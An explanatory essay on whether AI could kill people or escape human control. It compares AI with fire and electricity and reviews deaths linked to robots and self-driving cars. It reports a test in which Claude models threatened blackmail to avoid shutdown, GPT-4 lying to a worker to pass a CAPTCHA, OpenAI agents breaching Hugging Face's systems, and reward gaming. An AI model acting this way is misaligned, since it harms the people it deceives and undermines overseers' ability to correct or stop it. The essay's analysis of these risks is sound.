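# Could AI kill people or escape human control? The comparison with fire and electricity, the evidence, and the popular picture of AI as a danger

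## The comparison with fire and electricity, and what counts as a risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a text or writing a computer program. In January 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on stage in San Francisco that AI was one of the most important things humanity was working on, and "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". His interviewer, Kara Swisher, co-founder of the technology news site Recode, objected that fire is "pretty good". "Well, it kills people, too," Pichai answered, according to Gizmodo. He said people had learned to harness fire but had also needed to overcome its downsides, and so AI was important "but we have to be concerned about it".

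The remark sounds darker on its own than it did in the conversation. Vator reported that Pichai had just reminded the audience that they already used AI whenever Google translated a page for them or found their photographs of people hugging. Picciano's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai* relays a CNBC account in which Pichai also expected AI to help cure cancer, and called worry useful because nobody solves a problem without worrying about it first. Reports also differ on the tense he used. In Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) and Vator's report, people "have to" overcome the downsides of fire, which implies that they are still doing so, while Gizmodo has "had to".

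Pichai repeated the comparison within days at Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*, and again there two years later, as Bloomberg News reported in *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). In April 2023 he used it on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, according to Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*.

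The remark contains two claims. The first is that AI matters at least as much as fire or electricity, and the second is that AI, like fire, has a deadly side which people can learn to manage. Most of the early mockery was of the first claim. Gizmodo called it absurd, because the servers that run AI need electricity, and arrogant, because fire and electricity are natural phenomena that people harnessed, whereas AI is something companies build. But the second claim does not depend on the first, because how important something is does not determine how deadly it is. Asbestos killed a great many people without ever being as important as fire, while the printing press changed the world and killed hardly anyone directly.

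Pichai made the second claim more generally at Davos, where he said that with any technology, people need to "learn to harness the benefits while minimising the downsides". By 2023 he was less sure that they would have enough time to learn. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the text of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, he described a mismatch between how fast institutions adapt and how fast the technology develops, though he took comfort in how early people had begun to worry.

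The claim "It kills people" also leaves out how many people, how likely the deaths are, and over what period. Safety engineers have terms for specifying each of these.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A live mains wire behind a plastered wall is a hazard because, as Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns, contact with live parts at the normal mains voltage of 230 volts can kill. A family can walk past the wire every day for thirty years unharmed because nobody can touch it.

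Now a builder strips the plaster and leaves the wire bare at the height of a child's hand. The voltage is the same and so is the injury it would cause. What has changed is exposure. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' glossary of disaster terms, defines it as the situation of people and their property in places that a hazard can reach. The risk has gone up because the exposure has, while the hazard stayed as it was. (Behind the plaster the risk was small but never quite nil, since someone might have drilled into the wall to hang a picture.)

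A risk is how likely a stated harm is, and how severe it would be, for stated people over a stated period. This definition combines three sources. The Health and Safety Executive describes risk as the chance that a hazard will harm someone. *Understanding risk assessment*, from IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, adds how serious the harm could be, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, adds a period of time. "The wire is dangerous" names a hazard, while "there is a one in two hundred chance that the wire kills someone in this house within a year" states a risk that somebody can check, dispute or act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed at the request of governments, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

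The distinction matters in practice because there are different ways to make a house safer. Replastering the wall reduces the exposure. Disconnecting the wire removes the hazard, and with it the risk, but leaves the house without lights. Most people choose plaster, and the law allows it. Bassetlaw District Council, in its advice to employers in the English Midlands, says British law does not require them to eliminate all risk, only to protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable". Pichai's second claim was similarly that people could limit the harm from AI and still have the benefits, not that AI could be harmless.

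### One death, many deaths, everyone's death

Public debate about whether AI could "kill people" runs together three outcomes that have little in common except that somebody dies.

The smallest harm is the death of individuals, meaning one person or a few in a single event, such as a car crash or a wrong medical dose. Next is mass-casualty catastrophe, in which thousands or millions die and others survive. No agreed number of deaths marks where it begins. The largest is extinction, the death of every human being. Existential risk is a slightly wider term that covers the risk of extinction and of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a world in which people live on but can never again decide anything important for themselves.

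Fires have killed individuals and burned down cities, but no fire has come close to killing everyone. Taken literally, then, Pichai's comparison covers harm as great as the destruction of a city, but not the death of all humans. Informed people disagree sharply about whether AI could do more harm than fire.

It is unwise to merge the three into one number, because very different hazards can then look the same. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill exactly one person every year, and another has a one in eight billion chance each year of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives one expected death a year for each. But after the first kind of accident, somebody can investigate and change the rules, which may lower the next year's toll. The second kind would leave nobody to learn from it, so the process that Pichai described, in which people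 suffer the downsides of fire and gradually overcome them, could not happen.

Evidence about one outcome therefore does not apply to another without an argument connecting them. Many deaths in road accidents do not make extinction more likely, and those deaths still count even though there has been no catastrophe so far.

### Loss of control

A separate worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and are hard or impossible to bring back under it. Smaller, reversible cases are called control failures, such as a program that gets out of its test environment for an hour before an engineer shuts it down.

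Loss of control and deaths can each happen without the other. An AI system could copy itself onto rented servers, pay the rent by selling translations, and defeat every attempt to switch it off, all without harming anyone. A factory robot arm could crush a worker to death while still under human control, stopping as soon as a colleague presses the stop button.

The two worries are connected because people rely on control to limit every other kind of harm. If the stop button on the robot arm didn't work, the arm might kill more than one person. Bengio and colleagues report that hypothesised loss-of-control scenarios vary widely in severity, and that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Other experts find such catastrophes implausible, arguing that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that people monitoring them will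 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues reason that a severe scenario requires three things. AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as concealing what they do, carrying out long plans and withstanding attempts to stop them. They need a propensity to use those capabilities that way. And people have to deploy them where they have, or can get, the opportunity. This third condition is close to what safety engineers call exposure, which is lower when an electric wire is behind plaster. For AI, it depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a shop's help desk), what access the AI has to the internet and computing power, and what it is allowed to do, such as run code or move money. A model that could do great damage with a bank's passwords can do much less as a customer-service chatbot without them.

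The systems that matter most here are AI agents, which take a series of actions with software tools or machines, with little human direction between steps. When a chatbot drafts an email, a person still has to send it and might notice a mistake first, but an agent can send the email, read the reply and change an order without that check.

On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that no system at the time could cause a loss of control. By May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had estimated that one model succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR does not trust its measurements beyond that length. In July 2026, agents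 that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

None of this amounts to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, but a much less capable system could cause a fatal accident. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has reason to care about a badly designed medical chatbot.

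### Four routes to harm

How would an AI system come to hurt anyone? There are at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar kind of risk is malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine and take a dose that the chatbot made up.

Misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm. The software may work exactly as designed. For example, a criminal gang could have it write the code for an attack on a hospital's computers, and a ward could lose its patient records during an emergency. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

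Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In the standard example, which is harmless, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It still navigated competently, but towards the wrong goal, because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward in training.

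The goal can also be wrong from the start. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. The feedback rewarded a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted. As engineers make systems more capable, malfunctioning ones tend to become less dangerous, but misaligned ones may become more so. It therefore makes sense to treat the two separately, although Bengio and colleagues classify both as malfunctions.

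In the fourth route, slow dependence, people lose control gradually, without any single failure. A hospital might let software assign its beds and nurses for fifteen years, while the staff who could do it by hand retire. When the managers want to overrule the software, they can't run a ward without it. Bengio and colleagues call the society-wide version passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control even though no system has resisted anyone. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, contributes to this. They cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias and can weaken critical thinking.

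Some real cases will combine these routes. A fraudster can exploit a technical weakness to misuse somebody else's AI agent, by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads and follows. Someone could also deliberately set an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that it deserves its freedom. Misuse would then lead to loss of control without any misalignment at the start.

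### What each kind of evidence can settle

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. There is solid real-world data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but researchers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others, especially those from systems that do not exist yet. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench the wrong policies, while governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

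The safety history of fire and electricity is relevant to Pichai's second claim. It can show how people reduced deaths from them, how long that took, and which conditions they relied on that may not hold for AI. Records of deaths linked to AI systems can show whether AI already kills people, and how, but not whether it could cause extinction. Tests and incidents involving agents can show whether systems go beyond their instructions, and under what circumstances.

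For systems more capable than today's, there are theoretical arguments, which can establish what would follow if certain premises were true and so identify which premises to check for weakness. Scenario analysis checks whether each step in a proposed route to human extinction is physically possible. Surveys measure what researchers, forecasters and the public believe, which is evidence about AI only to the extent that the respondents know something about it. Studies of fiction and news coverage can explain how people formed their picture of the danger, but not whether that picture is accurate.

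## How fire and electricity were made safer, and where AI differs

Fire still kills many people, but the death rate has been falling for decades. *Epidemiologic characteristics of death by burn injury from 2000 to 2009*, a study of Colombia, cites a World Health Organization estimate that fires killed 195,227 people worldwide in 2008, most of them in poorer countries. *Global, regional and national burden of injuries caused by fire* reports that the age-adjusted death rate from fire and hot substances fell by about 2.2 per cent a year between 1990 and 2021, which means it roughly halved.

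The National Fire Protection Association's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026) reports 1.39 million fires and 3,920 deaths that year. Home fires accounted for three quarters of the civilian deaths and injuries. Even good records differ on the death toll. For 2023, the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* gives 3,670 deaths, while the U.S. Fire Administration's rate of 13.1 deaths per million people implies about 4,400.

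Many victims die of smoke before the flames reach them. Carbon monoxide, an odourless gas, replaces oxygen in the blood, and sleeping people may not notice until they are too weak to leave. Concord Monitor's *NH fire deaths fall, but officials say more could have been saved* (2026) reported that 82 per cent of New Hampshire's fatal fires in 2025 broke out between six in the evening and six in the morning. The fires killed 18 people, and only four of the 14 homes definitely had a working smoke alarm.

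Worldwide statistics usually count electrocution together with other accidents, so the figures here are older and cover single countries. *A Unique Case of Unilateral Vocal Cord Palsy Following an Electrocution Injury*, a medical case report, gives over a thousand deaths a year from electric injuries in the United States, and 8,945 in India in 2011. A current that crosses the chest can disrupt the heart's rhythm so that it stops pumping blood. Current also burns the tissue it passes through. *Patient outcomes after electrical injury* lists the amount of current and its path through the body among the main factors in how badly someone is hurt.

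### How electricity became safer

In the 1880s, companies strung badly insulated lighting cables over the streets of New York, among the telegraph and telephone wires. On 11 October 1889, John Feeks, a lineman, was clearing dead telegraph wires near City Hall when he touched one that was in contact with a high-voltage cable some distance away. The current killed him, and his body hung burning in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. An 1884 state law had ordered the companies to bury their wires, but they had mostly ignored it. Within months of Feeks's death, city workers were cutting wires down.

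Thomas Edison had a commercial interest in raising alarm about alternating current, because his company sold direct current and his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating. Edison campaigned against alternating current as a killer. Its high-voltage wires did kill people, but he was wrong that nobody could make it safe enough to live with.

Insurers paid for fires started by bad wiring, so they had a reason to write rules before governments did. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to look for fire risks in the electric lighting of the Chicago world's fair. The next year he opened the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose purpose today includes preventing deaths from both fire and electricity, dates from 1896, according to NVFC's *NFPA Releases Report on Fatal Firefighter Injuries in the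 U.S. for 2025*. By then American electricians had several rival sets of wiring rules, and in 1897 engineers, insurers and architects merged them into one National Electrical Code.

The devices came one at a time, and each covered a danger that the earlier ones did not. A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows, cutting the supply before the wires in the wall overheat. It prevents fires but does little for a person who touches a live wire. British household circuits in the 1950s carried between 5 amperes for lighting and 30 for heaters and cookers, according to *Domestic Deaths from Electrocution* (Camps, 1956). Less than a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill, so someone could die without the fuse melting.

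Earthing dealt with part of this by connecting the metal case of an appliance, such as a washing machine, to the ground with a wire. If a live wire works loose inside and touches the case, a large current flows to earth and melts the fuse, ideally before anyone touches the machine. The residual-current device protects a person who touches a live wire directly. It compares the current flowing out along one wire with the current coming back along the other. If the returning current is a few hundredths of an ampere lower, some is leaking through something, possibly a human body, and the device cuts the supply within a fraction of a second. Charles Dalziel, an American engineer, had measured in volunteers how much current stops a person from letting go of a wire. In 1961, 72 years after Feeks died, he invented a version of the device for ordinary homes.

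In between, people continued to die in electrical accidents, about a hundred a year in England and Wales by Camps's count. He found that accidents were rare where an expert had done the wiring, and he blamed most of the deaths on householders who did their own wiring, ignored damaged insulation or made repairs with the power on. Some had felt "little shocks" from an appliance beforehand and had not asked anyone about them.

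This slow process worked because electrical accidents were frequent, local and visible. Inspectors had many cases to compare. One bad wire killed one person or burned one building, and the rest of the city carried on. The accidents left a body or a scorched wall, and usually a broken part to examine. Some were too odd for anyone to have foreseen. *High-Voltage Electrical Shock Without Injury* describes how a circus worker used an elephant to raise a metal tent pole, which touched an overhead power line and killed both the elephant and its trainer.

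Fire safety also needed continuing attention. Home fires kill fewer Americans than they did in 1980, but there were 8.9 deaths for every 1,000 reported home fires in 2024, up from 7.1 in 1980, according to the National Safety Council. An NFPA fact sheet, summarised in TheBigRedGuide's *NFPA Releases Fact Sheet*, attributes this to flammable contents and open floor plans, which let a fire spread faster. Houses and their contents had changed, and the old rules covered them less well.

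### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think people could make AI safer in the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can keep it under control by mostly familiar means.

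Their argument depends on the distinction between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Adoption is slow even though invention can be fast, and they say their conclusion would hold however fast invention became. Electric motors barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little from them until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later, in September 2025, therefore warns readers that they may have misunderstood the thesis if they took it up because OpenAI's GPT-5 model had disappointed them.

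Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes can kill people, largely because a complex model is hard to test in advance for every situation in which it will be used. They give the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting cases that doctors already knew about.

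Companies may still neglect safety to beat their competitors, as they did before AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fire safety in American garment factories, steamboats, mines and early aviation as cases where firms competed this way until regulation made them bear the cost. They also recommend technical safeguards familiar from electrical work. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a set limit. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

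This argument is strong for AI products that work like medical devices or cars, but weaker where harm is hard to trace, as in the essay's example of social media. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms that choose social media posts have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The second group may never cause the kind of visible accident that led people to write wiring rules.

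Slow adoption also does not slow attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs, but argued that AI carries risks which even its developers do not foresee, and that this could justify governments in keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded the point about attackers in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case about misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

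Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, where teenagers brought down major websites and malicious programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage. Engineers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster, and paying people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. They want hospitals, schools and power grids protected in the same way, along with better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They think restrictions on the most capable models would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only that far behind. They also admit that the transition was painful last time and that the American government has so far done little to prepare for this one, so the protections could work but still arrive late.

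Slow adoption is not a complete safeguard, because an AI system can cause harm before any hospital or bank adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risk mainly in deployment and much less in development, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI. This single incident does not refute a thesis about what happens over decades, and OpenAI could investigate it afterwards, much as a fire inspector would investigate a fire.

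*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

### When the first serious mistake may be the last

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017) that learning from mistakes works only for less powerful technologies. After people "messed up with fire", he wrote, they invented fire extinguishers, and after car crashes they invented seat belts. He called this an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, because even one mistake would be too many. He considered thinking through possible failures in advance safety engineering, not scaremongering, and his model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything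 that could go wrong before they sent astronauts to the Moon.

Tegmark's conclusion follows if an AI system could kill everyone or put itself permanently beyond human control, because people would have no chance to correct the rules afterward. Whether an AI system could do so is a separate question, which depends on arguments about the goals such systems might have and the power they might gain. Someone who rejects those arguments can accept Tegmark's point about mistakes without worrying that AI will cause such a disaster.

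The Apollo programme, which Tegmark holds up as an example of getting things right in advance, got to the Moon partly by learning from a fatal fire. In January 1967, three astronauts died when their sealed capsule caught fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The engineers had foreseen a great deal, but they had filled the cabin with pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA then changed the cabin atmosphere, the materials and the hatch.

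Nuclear weapons suit his argument better. Before the first atomic test, physicists had to calculate whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because they could not try it and correct a mistake afterwards. They correctly concluded that it could not. But even careful people can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, but humanity survived that error, as it would not have survived an equally large one about the atmosphere.

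Both sides can accept that small AI failures will come before any very large one. They disagree about whether people will learn the right lesson from the small ones, as they could have from the small shocks of a faulty appliance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. Tegmark's side can answer that this only catches faults that appear while a system is weak. A system that behaves well because it has no opportunity to do otherwise would pass every early test, so the first failure to reveal the fault could be disastrous.

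### Four ways in which AI is unlike fire

A firebreak, a strip of ground cleared of fuel, often works because fire cannot plan a way across, but an AI agent can sometimes plan a way past a barrier. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes how researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 model to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, by hiring a person to solve it, but did not tell it how to persuade anyone. The model pretended to be a human with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the test for it.

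The ability to plan makes AI harder to control than fire, because a system blocked from one route may find another. This can happen even if, as Brookings argues, AI models are tools that have no purposes of their own and act only on the goals people give them. GPT-4 had no purpose of its own in the earlier example, but it pursued the goal people gave it by a method they had not wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more useful response to this risk, which is to worry less about how clever a system is and more about what it can reach. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books trains should not be able to open the payroll. The ability to follow a plan also helps with safety, because people can give an AI system instructions, which they cannot do with fire.

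The second difference is that one AI model can run in millions of copies, and every copy has the model's flaws. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use different software, and each program has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day. On average one hospital's software fails each day, so within a week everyone knows that such software fails and can start to find out why. Now suppose the hospitals all use the same program, with the same daily chance of failing in every hospital at once. The average number of failures is the same, but there is about a 69 per cent chance that a whole year passes without any, so people may have no warning before all thousand hospitals lose their software on the same day.

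Real copies would rarely fail as neatly as this, because they meet different patients and different questions. But the example shows how shared software can take away the frequent, local accidents from which people learned to handle electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and compare it to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same system. They propose having many competing models, so that no single flaw affects everything. They use this to argue against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would make the copies more alike.

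Copying an AI model makes the worst single failure larger, but it can also make repairs much faster. Electricians have to replace dangerous wiring one house at a time, and some houses keep it for decades. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer in an afternoon, provided it has found the flaw and the correction does not introduce a new one. It cannot do that for models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

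Third, engineers do not fully specify how an AI model behaves. The maker of a fuse chooses the metal and its thickness so that it melts at a known current, and can explain afterwards why it did or did not melt. The developers of an AI model choose the training data and what to reward. The training process then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the results score well, without anyone specifying what each setting is for. Brookings describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. It circled the same targets indefinitely and never finished the race, because circling earned more points.

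This makes AI harder to manage, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. New versions also arrive often, and the results of testing last year's model may not apply to this year's, whereas copper conducts electricity as it did in 1889. A fair reply is that people used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone understood combustion, and they managed it with hearths, chimneys and buckets of water. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want safeguards around the model that work whatever goes on inside it, such as an independent check on each action that could do damage. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are, which is easier for a braking system than for an agent with access to the whole internet.

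The last difference is that an AI system may respond to attempts to stop it, whereas an electric current does nothing to prevent someone from switching off the mains. According to Brookings, Anthropic disclosed that in a test, its Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's extramarital affair if he shut the system down before it had finished its tasks.

If this behaviour persists in more capable systems, it makes AI harder to manage in a way that rules like those for wiring cannot fix. It would also make a clean safety record less reliable as evidence. An inspector who finds no faults in a building for ten years can reasonably trust the wiring more, because inspection does not change how wiring works. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might build up an equally clean record and still be dangerous.

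Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model while it runs, which they could never do with a human liar, and can use other AI systems to help catch deception. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the value of this advantage depends on how people design the systems and how much they invest in understanding them. A simpler precaution is to put the off switch where the AI system cannot reach it, for example on the power supply of the building that houses the computers, though this works only as long as every copy of the system is in that building.

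## Deaths already linked to AI systems

People have already died in events that involved automated and AI systems. Factory robots have crushed workers, self-driving cars have been in fatal crashes, people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and armies have bombed targets that software helped them find. If fire "kills people", as Pichai said, then so does AI, but the machine's role in the death differs among these cases.

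An AI system would be the sole cause of a death if it did the harm and no person had made a mistake or had a chance to prevent it. It is a contributing cause if the victim would probably have lived without it, but would also have lived if somebody had acted differently, just as bad brakes and a drunk driver can both cause the same crash. It can also be a tool for someone who means to kill. The public record does not show that an AI system was the sole cause of death in any of the cases below.

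### Factory robots

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, is usually described as the first person killed by a robot. On 25 January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the machine that normally fetched them was not working properly. Its arm struck him from behind and killed him. In 1983 a jury ordered the machine's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. The machine had no adequate way to warn people that it was approaching.

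This machine had no AI in the modern sense. It repeated programmed movements and could not detect a person in the aisle. Even this death had more than one cause, because Williams would also have lived if the plant had stopped the machine before anyone climbed in.

Robot-related deaths at work have stayed rare. Larry Layne, a researcher at the American government's institute for workplace safety, found 41 in the United States between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, out of roughly five thousand fatal work injuries annually. In most cases, a robot fixed in one place hit a worker while moving under its own power. The usual remedy is a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens, which reduces workers' exposure without requiring a more intelligent robot.

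Robots that recognise objects can fail in a new way, by misidentifying what is in front of them. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed to death a man who was inspecting it. Police suspected that it had mistaken him for a box of peppers.

### Cars that drive themselves

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the federal accident investigation report, shows that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 45 miles an hour, and an alert driver could have stopped in little more than half that distance.

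The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, normal braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the woman in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

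The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and failing to guard against their growing complacency about the automation. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

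Every cause on that list is something a person or an organisation did. The software's failure to recognise a woman with a bicycle appears in the account of the crash but not among its official causes. Accident investigators look for causes that somebody can change, and Uber knew that its test software made mistakes, which is why it put a person in the car. The software was still a contributing cause in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

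Far more people use driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible, than ride in driverless cars. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. That count covers only Tesla and ends in August 2023, so it is a minimum.

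In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system, and the driver 67 per cent. The driver had been reaching for his dropped phone in 2019 when his car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. The percentages are a judgement of legal responsibility rather than a measurement, but they reflect a common-sense view that a company can share the blame when its product encourages people to stop paying attention.

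Robotaxis have no human driver to share the blame for a crash. The largest American operator, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist died after he hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian and was then struck by another driver, who fled.

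Many less serious crashes follow the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more someone ran into it from another direction. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by driving too cautiously. One stopped in the right-hand lane of a motorway it was not equipped to drive on, and a car swerving round it knocked a pickup truck off the road and down a drop of more than 15 feet.

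### How many miles would show that a robotaxi is safer

Driving a thousand miles without killing anyone doesn't show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, because they nearly always manage that too. To find how many miles would be enough, suppose that the fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and that deaths happen independently. The chance of driving *N* miles with no deaths is then *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. So if the fleet has driven *N* miles without a death, any true rate above 3/*N* would have made that record less than 5 per cent likely. Statisticians call 3/*N* the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

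RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in its 2016 study *Driving to Safety*. It took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*N* equal to that rate gives

*N* = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, almost enough to show that its death rate was below RAND's rate for human drivers if nobody had died. With no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would have been 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. At the company's own estimate of over 4 million miles a week, about one more week of driving without a death would have brought the bound below the human rate.

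But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the upper bound rises to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. The difference between two and three could easily be luck, so the higher bound does not mean that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

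A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of crash for Waymo and for human drivers. Leaving out crashes that were another driver's fault would return Waymo's count of deaths to zero, but it would also lower the human rate. The national average is only a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets. RAND calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, which at 4 million miles a week is more than forty years. A growing fleet would reach that total sooner, though the software might have changed several times by then.

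Researchers therefore count injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. However, these figures combine deaths with incapacitating injuries, so they do not give a separate death rate.

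Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but an outside study also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research body funded by American car insurers, found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The institute's president said the conclusion applied only to the small scale on which the cars then operated. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to a snowy mountain pass.

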